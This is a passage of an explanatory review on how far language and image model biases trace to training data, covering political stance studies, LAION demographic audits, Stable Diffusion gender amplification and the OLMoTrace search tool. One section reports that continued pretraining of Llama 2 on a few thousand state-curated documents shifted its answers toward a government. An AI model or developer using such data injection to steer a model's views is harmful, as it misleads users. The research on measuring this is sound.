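Much of the 0.88 correlation may come from a general political leaning. The left tends to support the first four policies in the table and oppose the last four. If a model took the left's side on all eight with equal strength, its stances would correlate with those in the table at 0.93. The high correlation is therefore good evidence that the data and the models lean the same way, but weak evidence that a model learned its position on migration from documents about migration. Law and order has the weakest stance in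 most of the datasets and also in most of the models, which suggests a closer match.

The correlation also does not link a model to its own corpus specifically. The stances of the four pretraining corpora correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so a model would match another model's corpus almost as well as its own. A more informative test would compare models trained on corpora whose stances differ.

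The single left–right scale may increase the apparent agreement. A document that favours both generous welfare and strict border control fits neither side well, and the classifier may label it neutral. In the first version of the study, the researchers analysed only documents labelled left or right, so they could have excluded mixed documents like this before measuring their stances. The remaining documents would then look more consistently partisan than the whole corpus.

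Language models used as labellers may also share the slant of the models under study. A left-leaning labeller might mistake left-leaning text for neutral, which would fit the low detection rate for left-leaning articles. The error could also run the other way, since *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024) found that GPT-4 placed news sites slightly further left than a rating service did.

Above all, Ceron and colleagues did not change the training data to see whether the models would change. Waight, Yang and colleagues ran such a test with another kind of political content in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. They found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public web corpus, matched media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. They then gave an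 existing model, Llama 2, additional pretraining on such media. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to Chinese prompts were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Even small amounts of political text can therefore shift a model's answers, although documents concentrated at the end of training may have more effect than the same documents scattered through a large corpus.

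### Retrieving documents on a specific question

A random sample contains fewer relevant documents as the question becomes narrower. In the sample of example answers used in OLMo 2's post-training, only 73 documents took a position on spending cuts. A sample would usually contain no documents about a single court ruling.

Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, therefore retrieved documents by keyword. They took 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, for which a survey had asked Americans whether they agreed with the Court. For each case they searched several public corpora for terms from the dispute and the names of the parties. In Dolma, OLMo's training corpus, they found between 57 documents (on whether police need a warrant to enter private property) and 2,005 (on a programme for immigrants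 who arrived as children). A random sample of 200,000 documents would almost certainly have missed all 57.

Llama 3 70B scored each document from 1, strongly against the Court's decision, to 5, strongly in favour. The researchers put each case to the models 30 times, using six versions of the question. The correlation between the average document score and the models' answers was 0.57 for one version of OLMo and 0.63 for another. With 32 cases, the confidence interval for the second figure is roughly 0.36 to 0.80. The models' answers mostly did not correlate significantly with public opinion in the survey.

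These correlations are lower than those of Ceron and colleagues, but the test is harder, since a model has to match the corpus on individual disputes. It has a similar weakness, because a match with Dolma may reflect opinions that are common across the web. Most of the eight models Xu and colleagues tested correlated significantly with Dolma, including GPT-4o, whose training data are not public. Llama 3 70B, one of the eight models, also scored the documents, so its answers were compared with its own scores.

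Retrieval also depends on the choice of keywords. Searching for the names of the parties favours news and legal commentary over, say, a forum argument about abortion that never mentions a case. The researchers also left out long documents. They checked their results by repeatedly dropping a random fifth of the retrieved documents, and the scores hardly changed. This shows that no small group of documents determined the result, but the check cannot account for documents the keywords missed. Retrieval also cannot replace a sample for measuring how much of a corpus is political, because the search terms determine which documents are counted.

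### Counting every mention of a name

Some questions require counting every occurrence of a name in the training data. Language models tend to treat well-known people, places and products as more important than obscure ones. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) examines whether this follows from how often each name appears. A sample would be of little use for rare names. If one name appears 100 times in a corpus and another 300 times, a sample of one document in a thousand would probably contain neither.

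The researchers indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo 3's training corpus for exact text search and counted mentions of people, places, organisations, artworks and products, including their alternative names. From 5,000 random candidates of each type, they kept the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest, for a total of 2,000 names. They then repeatedly asked two OLMo models which of two names was more popular and turned the answers into a ranking.

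The ranking by popularity and the ranking by number of mentions had a correlation of 0.80 for the larger model and 0.74 for the smaller one, where 1 would mean identical order. But the researchers left out all names between the two extremes, which makes a high correlation likely, because even a model that could only tell famous names from obscure ones would do well. Within the 200 most-mentioned names of each type, the larger model's average correlation was 0.51, and within the 200 least-mentioned it was 0.31.

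Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow the training data more closely than real-world popularity, which they measured by visits to Wikipedia pages. Their main results do not test this directly. They compare mention counts with the models' judgements and with Wikipedia visits (a correlation of 0.76), but do not compare the judgements with the visits. Popular things get more mentions and more visits, so the models' rankings might match the visits just as well. Counting every mention in the training data gives accurate numbers for rare names, but it cannot show whether the judgements come from the mentions or from real-world popularity.

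### The cost of labelling and the effect of errors

Indexing the corpus took Mozafari and colleagues seven days on 16 machines with 380 processor cores each, or about a million core-hours, and the project needed about 100 terabytes of storage. That is a lot of computing and storage, but the same index can be used for other names and phrases.

Labels that depend on meaning are harder to scale up. The political classification by Ceron and colleagues took about 24 hours per 100,000 documents on one GPU. At that rate, 400 million documents would take about 11 years on one GPU, or four days on a thousand. People are far slower. One annotator needed 22 hours to record the stances of 200 documents on the eight issues, so a sample of 200,000 would take 22,000 hours. In practice, people label a small set of documents to check the software, and the software labels the rest.

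Processing more documents reduces sampling error but does nothing about the software's mistakes. Let θ be the true share of documents with some property, r the proportion of these that the software recognises, and f the proportion of all other documents that it labels wrongly. The measured share is then

$$\theta_{\text{measured}} = r\theta + f(1-\theta).$$

For rare properties, the software's labeling mistakes can be the larger source of error. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of items have a property and the software wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the items it flags are mistakes. Running the software on the whole corpus would have the same problem.

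If r and f are known, solving the equation for θ corrects the measured share:

$$\theta = \frac{\theta_{\text{measured}} - f}{r - f}.$$

*AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian tendencies in language models, uses this correction. The correction works only if the classifier's error rates were measured on the same kind of text as the corpus. The political classifier's false positive rate on neutral news articles was at least 10%, but it labelled only about 5.4% of the pretraining documents as political. Putting both numbers into the formula gives a negative share, which is impossible. The false positive rate must be much lower on ordinary web text than on news, presumably because a recipe is easier to recognise as neutral than a report on Congress. Finding the right rate would require labelling a random sample from the corpus.

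A correct total does not prove that the labels are correct either. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes a language model that estimated the share of hateful tweets in a collection at 43.0%, exactly the true figure. The model had missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones, and the errors happened to cancel. They might not cancel for tweets about one group, and a study of bias often needs the share for a specific group.

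Labelling errors can also create or hide relationships. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows that if a labelling model's mistakes are related to the factors a study compares, the study's conclusions can depend on which model the researchers chose. Human labels can help correct for this, but in the tests in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), these corrections led to more missed real effects as well as fewer false findings. The miss rate was up to 60 percentage points higher than when researchers simply pooled human and machine labels.

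The finding that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones is more reliable than the exact ratio between them. Suppose that the software labels 400 documents as left and 200 as right, and that it recognises 50% of left-leaning documents and 70% of right-leaning ones, roughly as Qwen did on the news articles. If all the labels are correct, the true numbers are 800 and 286, and the ratio rises from 2 to 2.8. If 200 of the left labels are false and all the right labels are correct, the ratio falls to 1.4. About 257 of the left labels would have to be false, with all the right labels still correct, for the left's majority to disappear. That seems unlikely, since Qwen gave false left and false right labels about equally often on the news articles, but nobody has measured this on the web pages that make up most of the corpus.

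## Comparing people in an image dataset with people in generated images

Researchers can compare the people in generated pictures with those in the training pictures only when the training pictures are public. For image generators, they have mostly used LAION, a family of datasets that a nonprofit of the same name compiled from captioned pictures on the web. LAION-400M contains about 400 million picture-caption pairs, and LAION-5B contains more than five billion. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on the English part of LAION-5B, which has 2.3 billion pairs.

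### What earlier audits found in LAION

The pairs come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The caption is usually the picture's alt text, a short description in the page's code that a browser can show or read aloud in place of the picture. Many alt texts have little to do with their pictures, so LAION's makers kept only pairs that scored above a threshold on CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches a picture. LAION distributes web links, so part of the dataset disappears as websites change. Girrbach and colleagues could still download 90.7% of the pairs in LAION-400M in September 2022.

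An image and its caption can match well and still be harmful. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, 2021) reported that LAION-400M contained pornography, depictions of rape, ethnic slurs and malign stereotypes. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a larger dataset was cleaner by running a hate-speech classifier on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B. The classifier flagged about 0.6% of the LAION-400M captions and 0.7% of the LAION-5B captions as hateful, a relative increase of nearly 12%. LAION-5B may have drawn on worse parts of the web, and its makers had also lowered the minimum CLIP similarity between image and caption from 0.30 to 0.28.

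The exact percentages depend on what the classifier counts as hate. It gave 0.90 out of 1 to a headline claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, though some readers would call that headline hostile politics rather than hate speech. The difference between the datasets is more reliable because the same classifier scored both.

Girrbach and colleagues also summarise two studies of how training on the larger dataset affected models. Al Sahili and colleagues found that CLIP-style models trained on the 2-billion-pair dataset had twice the gender skew of those trained on LAION-400M. In a 2024 study by Birhane and colleagues, the larger dataset made some large models 65% more likely to label Black men as criminals and 69% more likely to label Latino men that way, but made some smaller models less likely to do either. These results show that more data does not reliably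 reduce bias, but they do not show which pictures were responsible. Finding that out required identifying who was in the pictures.

### Labelling 200 million people

Girrbach and colleagues first used software to draw a box around each person in a picture. They set it to accept uncertain detections because they could discard false alarms later but could not recover people it had missed. They then dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, since at smaller sizes the software's gender labels matched human labels less than 90% of the time. This reduced about 277 million boxes to 199,931,986, in 107.5 million pictures. On two sets of pictures in which people had marked the boxes, the detector found 98% and 95% of the people, with only small differences between demographic groups.

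Next, three vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, labelled three million of the boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear. All three gave the same label to about 73% of these boxes. From those, the researchers built a balanced set of 100,000 examples, though for the rare "mixed" label they also accepted boxes on which only two models agreed. They used this set to train a smaller, faster classifier, which labelled the whole dataset.

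The classifier gave the expected label for 97.2% of the test pictures. This figure overstates its accuracy, because the test set consisted almost entirely of pictures on which the models had agreed and so contained few hard cases. On two other datasets, the classifier matched human labels 95% and 90% of the time.

Race was harder to classify. The researchers used seven categories: Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. For each one, they retrieved pictures whose captions contained a related term, such as the name of a country, and had the three models label a million people. They kept a person as a training example only if all three models assigned the category that the caption suggested. This happened in 33.5% of cases for the Black category and 2.7% for the Latino one. The resulting classifier was right on about 87% of its test examples.

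The researchers also compared the race labels with human judgements, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate that chance alone would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Kappa was 0.638 between the software and people, and 0.654 between one person and another. If chance alone produced agreement 20% of the time, a kappa of 0.65 would mean that two people chose the same label for 72% of the pictures. The software was thus about as consistent with a human judge as another human would be. Better software could not make the race figures much firmer, because people themselves do not agree on what they see.

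All the labels describe how someone looks in a picture, which may differ from how that person identifies. Girrbach and colleagues release the gender and race labels only on request, partly to prevent their use for surveillance.

### Who appears in the dataset, and with which words

About 42% of the labelled boxes show men, 35% show women, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Only 17% of the pictures with people show both men and women. When a picture shows only men, a model can learn to associate everything in its caption with men.

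In more than half of the boxes, the person's race was unclear. White people made up about 28% of all boxes and more than 56% of those with a race label. The next largest group, Black people, was about a quarter of that size. The true share of White people may be higher, since the classifier labelled them "unclear" more often than it did other groups. The proportions were similar in CC12M, another web-scraped dataset, which has 12 million pictures, so they are probably not unique to LAION.

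To measure associations with crime, the researchers compiled 63 words, such as "thief", "arrest" and "terrorist", and found the pictures with any of these words in their captions. They left out pictures with unclear or mixed labels. For each group g, they then calculated how much its share differed from its usual share of the dataset:

$$\Delta_g = \frac{P(g \mid \text{crime word})}{P(g)} - 1.$$

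Men's share was 57% higher than usual. The share of Black people was 51% higher, and the share of Middle Eastern people was 206% higher, or about three times the usual level. The shares of Southeast Asian, Latino and South Asian people were also higher, by 20%, 19% and 13%. The shares of White and East Asian people were both 22% lower.

These are relative changes, so their effect on the mix depends on the size of the group. A 206% increase would take a group from 2% of the dataset to about 6%. A 22% decrease would take 13 percentage points from a group that makes up 60%. PMI is the logarithm of the fraction in the formula, and is about 1.6 bits for Middle Eastern people and crime words.

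A crime word in a caption does not mean that the person in the picture is a suspect. The list includes "prosecution", "warrant" and "battery", and a caption with "arrest" could describe a police officer, a victim or an actor. A single figure for all 63 words also does not show whether a few of them, perhaps "terrorist", account for most of the Middle Eastern increase. The measurement may also be partly circular, because the race classifier learned the Middle Eastern category from pictures whose captions mentioned Middle Eastern countries, and many of those were probably news photographs. If it learned to associate military clothing with the category, it would overcount Middle Eastern people in pictures of conflict.

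Still, a model trained on these pairs can learn to associate the words with the faces without learning why they appear together, even if every caption is accurate.

Whether men or women get worse captions in LAION depends on the measure. Among captions that were not neutral in tone, 33% were negative for pictures of men, 21% for pictures of women, and 40% for pictures of Middle Eastern people. But a classifier built to detect hate speech against women and immigrants gave higher scores to captions for pictures of women. Many of its high scores went to sexual content.

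The researchers also had a model describe each person and looked for topics that were unusually common in each group's descriptions. These included weapons and the military for Middle Eastern men, and flowers and pregnancy for White women. Because the descriptions come from the pictures, they suggest that the association with conflict is not limited to the original captions. But the method is rough. One of the strongest topics for Black women was "curling", presumably because the software misclassified curly hair as the winter sport.

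### Predicting generated pictures from the dataset

To see how well counts like these predict a model's output, Girrbach and colleagues used 3,710 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the captions that contained it, kept the pictures that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women. They left out words with fewer than 100 captions.

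They then prompted Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 with phrases such as "A picture of a sailor". They planned to generate 100 pictures per word with each model, or 742,000 in total. They counted only pictures of exactly one person of clear apparent gender, so they kept generating until they had 100 of these or had made 500 attempts. This gave two numbers for each word, the share of women in the dataset (x) and the share of women in the generated pictures (y).

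A linear fit finds the straight line that best predicts y from x. The usual measure of how well it does so is R², which compares the errors of the line's predictions ŷ with the errors one would make by always guessing the average ȳ:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

R² was 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4, so the dataset predicts a good deal about which words produce women and which produce men. Predictions for single words are much less exact. With an R² of 0.63, the typical error is about 61% of the standard deviation between words. If the share of women varied between words with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, predictions would typically be off by about 18 points.

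The R² of 0.63 describes variation between words, not the share of the bias that the data cause. It would be the same if the dataset and the model both reflected a third factor, such as the text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses OpenAI's CLIP as its text encoder, and CLIP was trained on a different collection of web images that probably has many of the same associations.

R² also doesn't measure whether the model exaggerates. If the generated pictures for every word showed exactly half the share of women found in the dataset, all the points would lie on a straight line and R² would still be 1, the highest possible value.

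R² also depends on which words are tested. In a separate test with CLIP models, nearly all of 59 crime words leaned male in both the dataset and the model, but how strongly these words leaned in the dataset was only weakly correlated with how strongly they leaned in the model. Similarly, the correlation for names in the OLMo 3 study by Mozafari and colleagues was strong across the whole range but weaker within a narrow part of it.

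### What the unexplained part may be

About 36% of the variation between words remains unexplained, and sampling error in the generated pictures can account for little of it. With 100 pictures per word, sampling error would make up less than 3% of the variance if the standard deviation between words were 30 points.

A mismatch between datasets could contribute, because the counts come from LAION-400M but the two Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of LAION-5B. Girrbach and colleagues expected the two datasets to be similar, and their CLIP results suggest that the mismatch is not the main problem. For CLIP models trained on LAION-400M itself, they measured how much more closely each model associated a word with pictures of women than with pictures of men. R² was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on the test pictures. The relationship was not dramatically stronger than for Stable Diffusion,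 though the comparison is loose because the measure of bias is different.

Indirect associations are another possibility, since a model can learn to connect a job with women through other words in the captions. The relationship may also be curved. The researchers think Stable Diffusion pushes the share of women towards 0% or 100%, which would produce an S-shaped curve. But fitting curves instead of lines raised R² by only one to three percentage points, partly because many words whose dataset images showed mostly women still produced mostly men. An S-shaped curve centred on 50% would predict an even larger majority of women for those words.

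Gupta and Brown found something similar when they compared Stable Diffusion images with the American workforce. Across ten occupations traditionally associated with women, 57.6% of the images showed men. A general tendency to generate men would explain both findings better than exaggeration would, though neither study shows where such a tendency comes from.

### Why the race results were inconclusive

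Girrbach and colleagues tried the same comparison for race but could not draw a conclusion, because too few pictures of people who were not White had captions containing the words in their list. For a word with only 100 pictures of people, one would expect about 28 clearly White people, seven Black people and perhaps one or two from each smaller group. A share based on one or two pictures is mostly chance, so one could infer little from a weak correlation about what the model had learned. The researchers suggest experiments with rebalanced data instead. The crime-word figures for race show an association in LAION, but the transfer test has not established that Stable Diffusion reproduces it.

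Scarcity in the training data could itself cause bias, since a model that sees few people from a group may leave them out regardless of the prompt. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tried to distinguish this from learned associations by comparing images from opposite prompts, such as one for a rich person and one for a poor person. Too many White people in both sets of images would point to scarcity of other groups, while too many among the rich and too few among the poor would point to an association. On a scale from 0 (scarcity) to 1 (association), all eight models tested scored between 0.62 and 0.66.

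This suggests that adding more pictures of underrepresented groups would not be enough if the new pictures had the same associations as the old ones. But the score combines race with sex and age, and Luo and colleagues inferred the causes from the output without examining any training data.

### Measuring exaggeration

Whether a model exaggerates its data requires a different calculation. Seshadri and colleagues studied this in 2023 with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. They took 62 occupations, generated 500 pictures for each with each of four prompts, and compared them with 500 training pictures whose captions named the occupation. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures, amplification is

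$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|.$$

The result is positive when the output is further from an even split than the training data are, and negative when it is closer.

Among the engineers described earlier, women make up 25% in the training pictures and 10% in the generated ones, so A is 40 − 25 = 15 points. In the training pictures whose captions, like the prompts, do not state a gender, women's share is also 10%, so A is 40 − 40 = 0.

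Pictures whose captions state gender differ from the rest because people tend to mention what they find unusual. In the training data, 68% of the captions for female mechanics stated the person's gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. If 20 of 100 mechanics are women, removing the captions that state gender leaves about 6 women and 56 men, which lowers women's share from 20% to about 10%. A prompt for "a mechanic" resembles the remaining captions, so a model that copied its data faithfully should produce about 10% women.

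Captions and prompts differ in more than gender words. Captions for "president" include the presidents of companies and local associations, whereas the model usually generated heads of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also selected the 500 captions for each occupation that were most similar to the prompt. To measure similarity, they used a language model to turn sentences into lists of numbers and compared the lists. The table shows the average amplification in percentage points for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

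| Training captions used for comparison | All four prompts | "A photo of the face of…" | "A portrait photo of…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Most similar, without gender words | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

Better matching removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification. The remaining amplification was too small to distinguish from zero for the prompt "A photo of the face of…", but nearly nine points for "A portrait photo of…". The word "portrait" may have its own associations. The researchers found that portrait photos of an attorney usually showed a man, while images of an attorney at work usually showed a woman.

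In a final test, Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions themselves as prompts, which removes any difference in wording. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points, partly because many captions specify the gender, and the model generated the specified gender 98% of the time. For captions without gender words, average amplification was 2.05 points, which is still small.

### How much exaggeration is left

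The average leaves out occupations in which the majority changed from women to men or the reverse. This is reasonable because the formula handles such cases badly. If 60% of the training pictures and 40% of the generated ones showed women, A would be 10 − 10 = 0, despite a change of 20 points. But Girrbach and colleagues found that many words had a majority of women in the data and a majority of men in the output. The low average amplification therefore doesn't rule out a general shift towards men.

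Girrbach and colleagues did not remove captions that state a gender. Such captions tend to bring the shares in the dataset closer to 50%, which makes the generated shares look more extreme by comparison. This mismatch in wording may account for part of their S-shaped curve and some of the variation that the line could not explain.

A keyword search of captions will also miss pictures of engineers whose captions never use the word "engineer". Zhang and colleagues did not need such a search, because their generators took no prompts and learned from pictures that already had labels. For attributes that are clearly present or absent, the share in the output differed from the share in the data by an average of 0.71 percentage points for celebrity faces and 0.98 for clothes. For attributes that are a matter of degree, where classifiers are less reliable, the differences were 3.25 and 4.73 points.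 So a diffusion model can reproduce the proportions in its data quite closely when there is no prompt, text encoder or guidance to alter them.

Generation settings could account for some of the remaining difference. *How I Met Your Bias* trained models on artificial datasets with known imbalances and found that the same model's output was less biased than its training data at low guidance strength and more biased at high strength. The paper also varied only the number of noise-removal steps when generating portraits of a lawyer with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and the share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%. That range of nearly 4 points is close to the 4.35 points that Seshadri and colleagues could not explain by wording, even though the share of men had little room to rise.

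These studies suggest that Stable Diffusion mostly reproduces the gender balance of the images whose captions resemble its prompts, with some additional skew that varies with the prompt and the settings. Someone who types "engineer" and gets nine men and one woman sees the same result whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy. If much of the gap between training images and generated images comes from the difference between captions and prompts, developers could rewrite the training captions to resemble what users type, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest. Changing how the model generates pictures would not remove that difference.

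The same problem arises in any comparison of a corpus with a model's output, including text. A count of every sentence about engineers will include those that mention an engineer is a woman because the writer thought that notable. Researchers should compare a prompt without gender words with sentences that also lack them until the gender becomes clear. They also need to use the same classifier on both sides, report several prompts, and state the generation settings. Otherwise they may attribute a difference to the model when it comes from their choice of examples.

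### Why the evidence comes from old models

Researchers can make these comparisons only for models whose training images they can examine. Birhane and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that outsiders knew little about the data behind OpenAI's DALL-E or Google's Imagen, and developers of most newer image generators have not published their training data either. This is why Girrbach and colleagues tested 2022 versions of Stable Diffusion in a study published in late 2025.

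Studies of newer models often use labour statistics as the reference instead, so their conclusions depend on the country and occupations chosen. Gupta and Brown found that women's share of the people in generated images was on average 20 to 31 percentage points below the American workforce figures, depending on the version of Stable Diffusion. *BAFIS* (2026) compared several image models with German labour statistics and found no increase in bias relative to them. We can't tell from either result whether the models exaggerated their training data, because a model could match the workforce figures by exaggerating a smaller imbalance in that data, or differ from them by accurately reproducing skewed data.

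Counting the men and women in generated images can miss stereotypes in how they are shown. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) asked image generators for men and women in the same jobs. The generators drew the requested gender, but showed the man working and the woman posing for the camera. Girrbach and colleagues' descriptions of each person in LAION could show whether women also pose more often in the training images, at least for models trained on LAION.

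Even Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose training images are public, cannot be fully inspected, because OpenAI has never released the data used to train its text encoder. Seshadri and colleagues could not determine how much of the remaining amplification came from that data.

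## Searching the training data for the words of an output

Counts across a corpus help explain tendencies that appear over many outputs. Someone who receives a single offensive or false sentence from a model usually wants to know whether the same words were in the training corpus. If the corpus is public, a computer can search it, but scanning trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long.

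### How a suffix array works

The solution is to sort the text's suffixes in advance. A suffix is everything from one word to the end of the text, so the corpus "the nurse said the nurse left" has six. The table lists them in alphabetical order.

| Row | Suffix | Starts at word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 6 |
| 2 | nurse left | 5 |
| 3 | nurse said the nurse left | 2 |
| 4 | said the nurse left | 3 |
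| 5 | the nurse left | 4 |
| 6 | the nurse said the nurse left | 1 |

The last column (6, 5, 2, 3, 4, 1) is the suffix array. The computer stores only these numbers and looks up the words in the original text. Because the list is sorted, all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. "The nurse" begins rows 5 and 6, so it occurs twice. To find those rows, the program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats. A list of a trillion entries takes about 40 such steps.

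One lookup finds the longest match that starts at a given word, even when the full phrase is not in the corpus. For example, "the nurse quit" is not in the corpus, but it would belong between rows 5 and 6. The suffix with the longest matching beginning must be one of these two neighbours. Both begin with "the nurse", so that is the longest match.

*Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a search engine that can look up the words of an output in trillions of tokens of training data. A single lookup takes about 20 milliseconds, according to *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), an account by the search engine's developer.

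### OLMoTrace

In April 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which develops OLMo, released a tool that searches a model's training data for the words of its answers. *OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. For the largest OLMo 2 model, the tool searches the whole corpus of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data.

For each token in the answer, the tool first finds the longest span of tokens starting there that occurs in the corpus. It then drops any span that lies inside another. Spans cannot continue past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half.

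Next, it selects the rarest spans. It multiplies together the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each span,

$$P(\text{span}) = \prod_i p(x_i),$$

and keeps the spans with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. Suppose that a stock phrase has six tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus, and a technical phrase has four that each make up 0.001%. The products are 10⁻¹² and 10⁻²⁰, so the technical phrase ranks higher although it is shorter. When the developers ranked spans by length instead, the tool found less relevant documents.

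The third step retrieves up to ten documents for each span, chosen at random if there are more. The fourth merges overlapping spans into one highlight and combines passages from the same document. Finally, the tool ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula that gives higher scores to documents that share many words with the prompt and the answer, especially uncommon words.

Merging can mislead users. If one document contains "nurses are naturally caring" and another contains "naturally caring and patient", the tool may highlight "nurses are naturally caring and patient" although no document contains the whole phrase. Liu (2025) warns users about this in *Going beyond open data*. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes a similar tool that labels each document by whether it contains the whole output or only part of it.

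An answer of 450 tokens has about 100,000 possible spans, and the developer estimates that looking up every one would take 20 minutes. With one lookup per starting position and many lookups running in parallel, the search took an average of 4.46 seconds in a test on 98 conversations.

The documents are often only loosely related to the answer. A human expert rated documents from an early version of the tool on a scale from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match). The average was 1.90 for the top document and 1.43 for the top five. For the final version, GPT-4o gave averages of 1.82 and 1.50. It rated 63% of the top documents 2 or higher, so in more than a third of the conversations even the top document was off topic or too general. For example, the phrase "has been involved in philanthropy" in an answer about Celine Dion may match a page about someone else.

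At its release, OLMoTrace covered two sizes of OLMo 2 and a related model called OLMoE. Willison quotes Ai2's announcement that it also works with Olmo 3, which came out in November 2025. Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (July 2026) still described it as a tool for Ai2's own open models. The method would work for any language model, but it requires the training corpus, so outsiders cannot use it to trace the answers of ChatGPT or Gemini.

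### The same stereotype in old and new words

Suppose someone asks a model why so few engineers are women, and it answers, "Women are simply not wired for engineering." If a forum post in the training data contains "not wired for engineering", the search will probably find it, because the phrase is fairly rare. The user can then read the post and see whether its writer agreed with the phrase, quoted it or criticized it.

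Suppose the model instead answers, "A feel for machines comes more easily to sons than to daughters." The claim is much the same, but if that wording doesn't appear in the corpus, the search will find only fragments such as "comes more easily to", in documents on any subject. The forum post may have contributed to both answers, but the search can connect it only to the first.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgements that OLMo 2 made in several languages. Little of the text matched the training data word for word, and most of the matches were in the reasoning around a judgement, not in the judgement itself. The paper treats this as evidence against the model repeating memorised judgements. That may be right, but OLMoTrace looks for long, rare spans, and a judgement is usually short and in ordinary words, so the tool would find few matches in it even if the model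 had memorised it.

### What a match is worth

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as the cause of an output or as evidence that it is true. They chose word matching because they assumed that documents with the same wording as an output are likely to have influenced it. They judged that influence functions, which estimate this influence from gradients, would require too much computation for trillions of tokens.

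Matches are also common in text written by people. Ai2 reports that Tuhin Chakrabarty's group at Stony Brook University searched top-selling self-published books on Amazon for phrases that appear in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. Such phrases covered 41.6% of the text in books with substantial detected AI writing and 37.2% in books with none. In award-winning or nominated literature they covered 19.1%, so the kind of book mattered more than the use of AI. A rare phrase that matches an older text is therefore weak evidence of copying unless it is long or such matches are clearly more frequent than in comparable human writing.

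In the best example of a successful trace, OLMo 2 13B generated the false claim that its knowledge ended in August 2023, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. Ai2 used OLMoTrace to find the date in post-training examples, then removed statements about knowledge cutoffs from the 32B model's post-training data. The match is convincing because the claim is specific and the examples come from a stage of training that teaches a model how to answer questions. Liu does not report how the 32B model answered the same question, which would have roughly tested whether the examples caused the false claim.

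### How changes in wording affect the search

Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, tested OLMoTrace on code. To imitate a model that copies code but renames its variables, they altered fragments from a collection of 100,000 pieces of code. If a word was longer than three characters and appeared at least three times in a fragment, their program had a 20% chance of replacing it with a random string.

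They then checked how high each search method ranked the true source. Their measure, the mean reciprocal rank, is

$$\mathrm{MRR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Q|}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_i},$$

where |Q| is the number of fragments. A source in first place counts as 1, one in fourth place as 0.25 and a missing one as 0. The table shows the results as percentages.

| Fragment length | OLMoTrace | Fingerprints | Hybrid |
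|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| 30 tokens | 39.2 | 68.3 | 68.9 |
| 60 tokens | 44.3 | 84.2 | 89.6 |
| 480 tokens | 67.3 | 97.8 | 99.3 |

The fingerprint method, called Winnowing, cuts code into overlapping strings of five characters and compares a selection of them. Changing a name in the code alters only a few of these strings. In OLMoTrace, each changed name breaks a long match into short pieces that many other files also contain. The hybrid method uses a neural network to pick 100 candidates and then ranks them by their fingerprints.

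The comparison is somewhat unfair to OLMoTrace, because the other two methods were tested on easier data, in which half of the fragments kept their original names. The easier test probably explains little of the gap, since doubling the renaming rate lowered the hybrid's average score by only 1.5 points. A bigger limitation is that Gurioli and colleagues give no OLMoTrace score for unchanged code, so it is unclear how much of its weakness comes from renaming.

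In ordinary prose, changing "girls" to "women" in a copied insult breaks a match in the same way, and a paraphrase can leave nothing to match. *TRACEALIGN* (2025), which uses a suffix array to trace unsafe answers, lists this as a limitation and suggests searching by meaning instead.

### Searching by meaning

To search by meaning, software turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network has learned to make similar for texts with similar meanings. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

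$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

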